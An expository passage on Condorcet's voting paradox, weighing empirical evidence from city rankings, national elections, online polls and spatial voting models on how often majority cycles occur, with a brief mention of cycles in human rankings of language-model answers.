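Winners tend to become less common as disagreement grows. For 30 impartial voters, the normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.21 that there is a winner. The city rankings produce winners more often than that, but their 30 votes are drawn with repetition from only 12 indicators, which makes ties less likely. Allowing for this raises the benchmark to roughly a third, so the city rankings behave almost like random ones. The indicators conflict because large cities tend to have good healthcare but also more pollution.

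Political scientists often give another explanation, that voters judge parties by their position on a line from left to right. Barbaro and Kurella found that people rate a party lower the further it is from their own position, and this distance accounts for about half of the variation in ratings. Their estimates suggest that distance matters much less in some elections than in others, since the average slope is −2.32 with a standard deviation of 1.65 across elections, although they describe the effect as much the same in every election.

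Preferences are rarely single-peaked in the strict sense that guarantees a winner. Only 1.3 percent of Boehmer and Schaar's elections are single-peaked, and most would still not be if 20 of the 30 voters were removed. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, describing the ratings takes two or three dimensions in most elections. Voters rarely rank the centrist option last, however, and this is what matters for avoiding a cycle. About 80 percent of the Dutch respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties in the example, and fewer than 20 percent ranked D66 last of the three.

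Majority preferences among a few parties need not form a cycle, even with several dimensions. Suppose voters' ideal points are spread symmetrically around a centre, as in a normal distribution, and voters prefer the nearer of two parties. The party closer to the centre then gets more than half of the votes, because the centre is on its side of the line halfway between the two parties. Majority preference therefore ranks all the parties by their distance from the centre, whatever the number of dimensions. A finite electorate is only roughly symmetric, so a cycle can still occur among parties at similar distances from the centre.

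Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann tested a spatial model of this kind with real data in 2012. Song reports that it fitted ballots and American survey responses better than the impartial culture did. Tideman and Plassmann then simulated a million elections for each of several electorate sizes. With 1,000 voters, 0.53 percent of the elections had a cycle, and the share tended to zero as the number of voters grew.

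When opinion leans even slightly one way, a large electorate is much less likely than a small one to reverse that lean by chance. If each voter prefers a to b with probability 0.52, then b beats a in about one in 400 elections with 5,000 voters, but in about 41 percent of elections with 33 voters. A committee may therefore have a cycle even if the population it is drawn from has none. This is probably one reason the online polls lack a majority winner so much more often than political elections do.

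### Are elections a fair test?

Barbaro and Kurella conclude that the paradox has "virtually no empirical relevance" in national elections. Their data and the ranked ballots strongly support this. But most of the theorems about the absence of a majority winner concern long lists of alternatives or whole spaces of policies, and elections provide little evidence about either.

Parties and voters have narrowed the options by the time an election is held. A party that beats its four rivals might still lose to a policy that no party proposes. Under McKelvey's theorems, a chain of majority votes can run through the entire policy space, so a clear winner among five parties doesn't contradict them. Such a result shows that majorities can rank the few options on the ballot consistently, and perhaps that competition or nomination rules keep out options that would create cycles.

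Committees and groups of friends can choose from much longer lists, but they seldom record full rankings. The online polls are the closest large collection, and a quarter of them have no majority winner. It is unclear how many of those involve cycles. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, 14 percent of the elections have no strict winner, but in more than half of these some candidate doesn't lose to any rival. Users also choose which decisions to bring to an online voting service, so these polls aren't a random sample of group decisions.

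Lists can also be long when people rank a language model's possible answers. Liu and colleagues proved that, under the same random models as before, a cycle becomes almost certain as the list grows for a fixed group of at least three people.

Defenders of the random models can therefore argue that national elections test the models where they matter least. Critics can reply that the models also fail on short lists, where evidence is plentiful, and that nothing suggests people start ranking at random when the list gets longer. The rankings of boxers and cities show that the answer depends on what a group is judging. Researchers would need complete rankings of long lists from many small groups to settle the question for committees, and would have to collect them whether or not the groups had trouble deciding.
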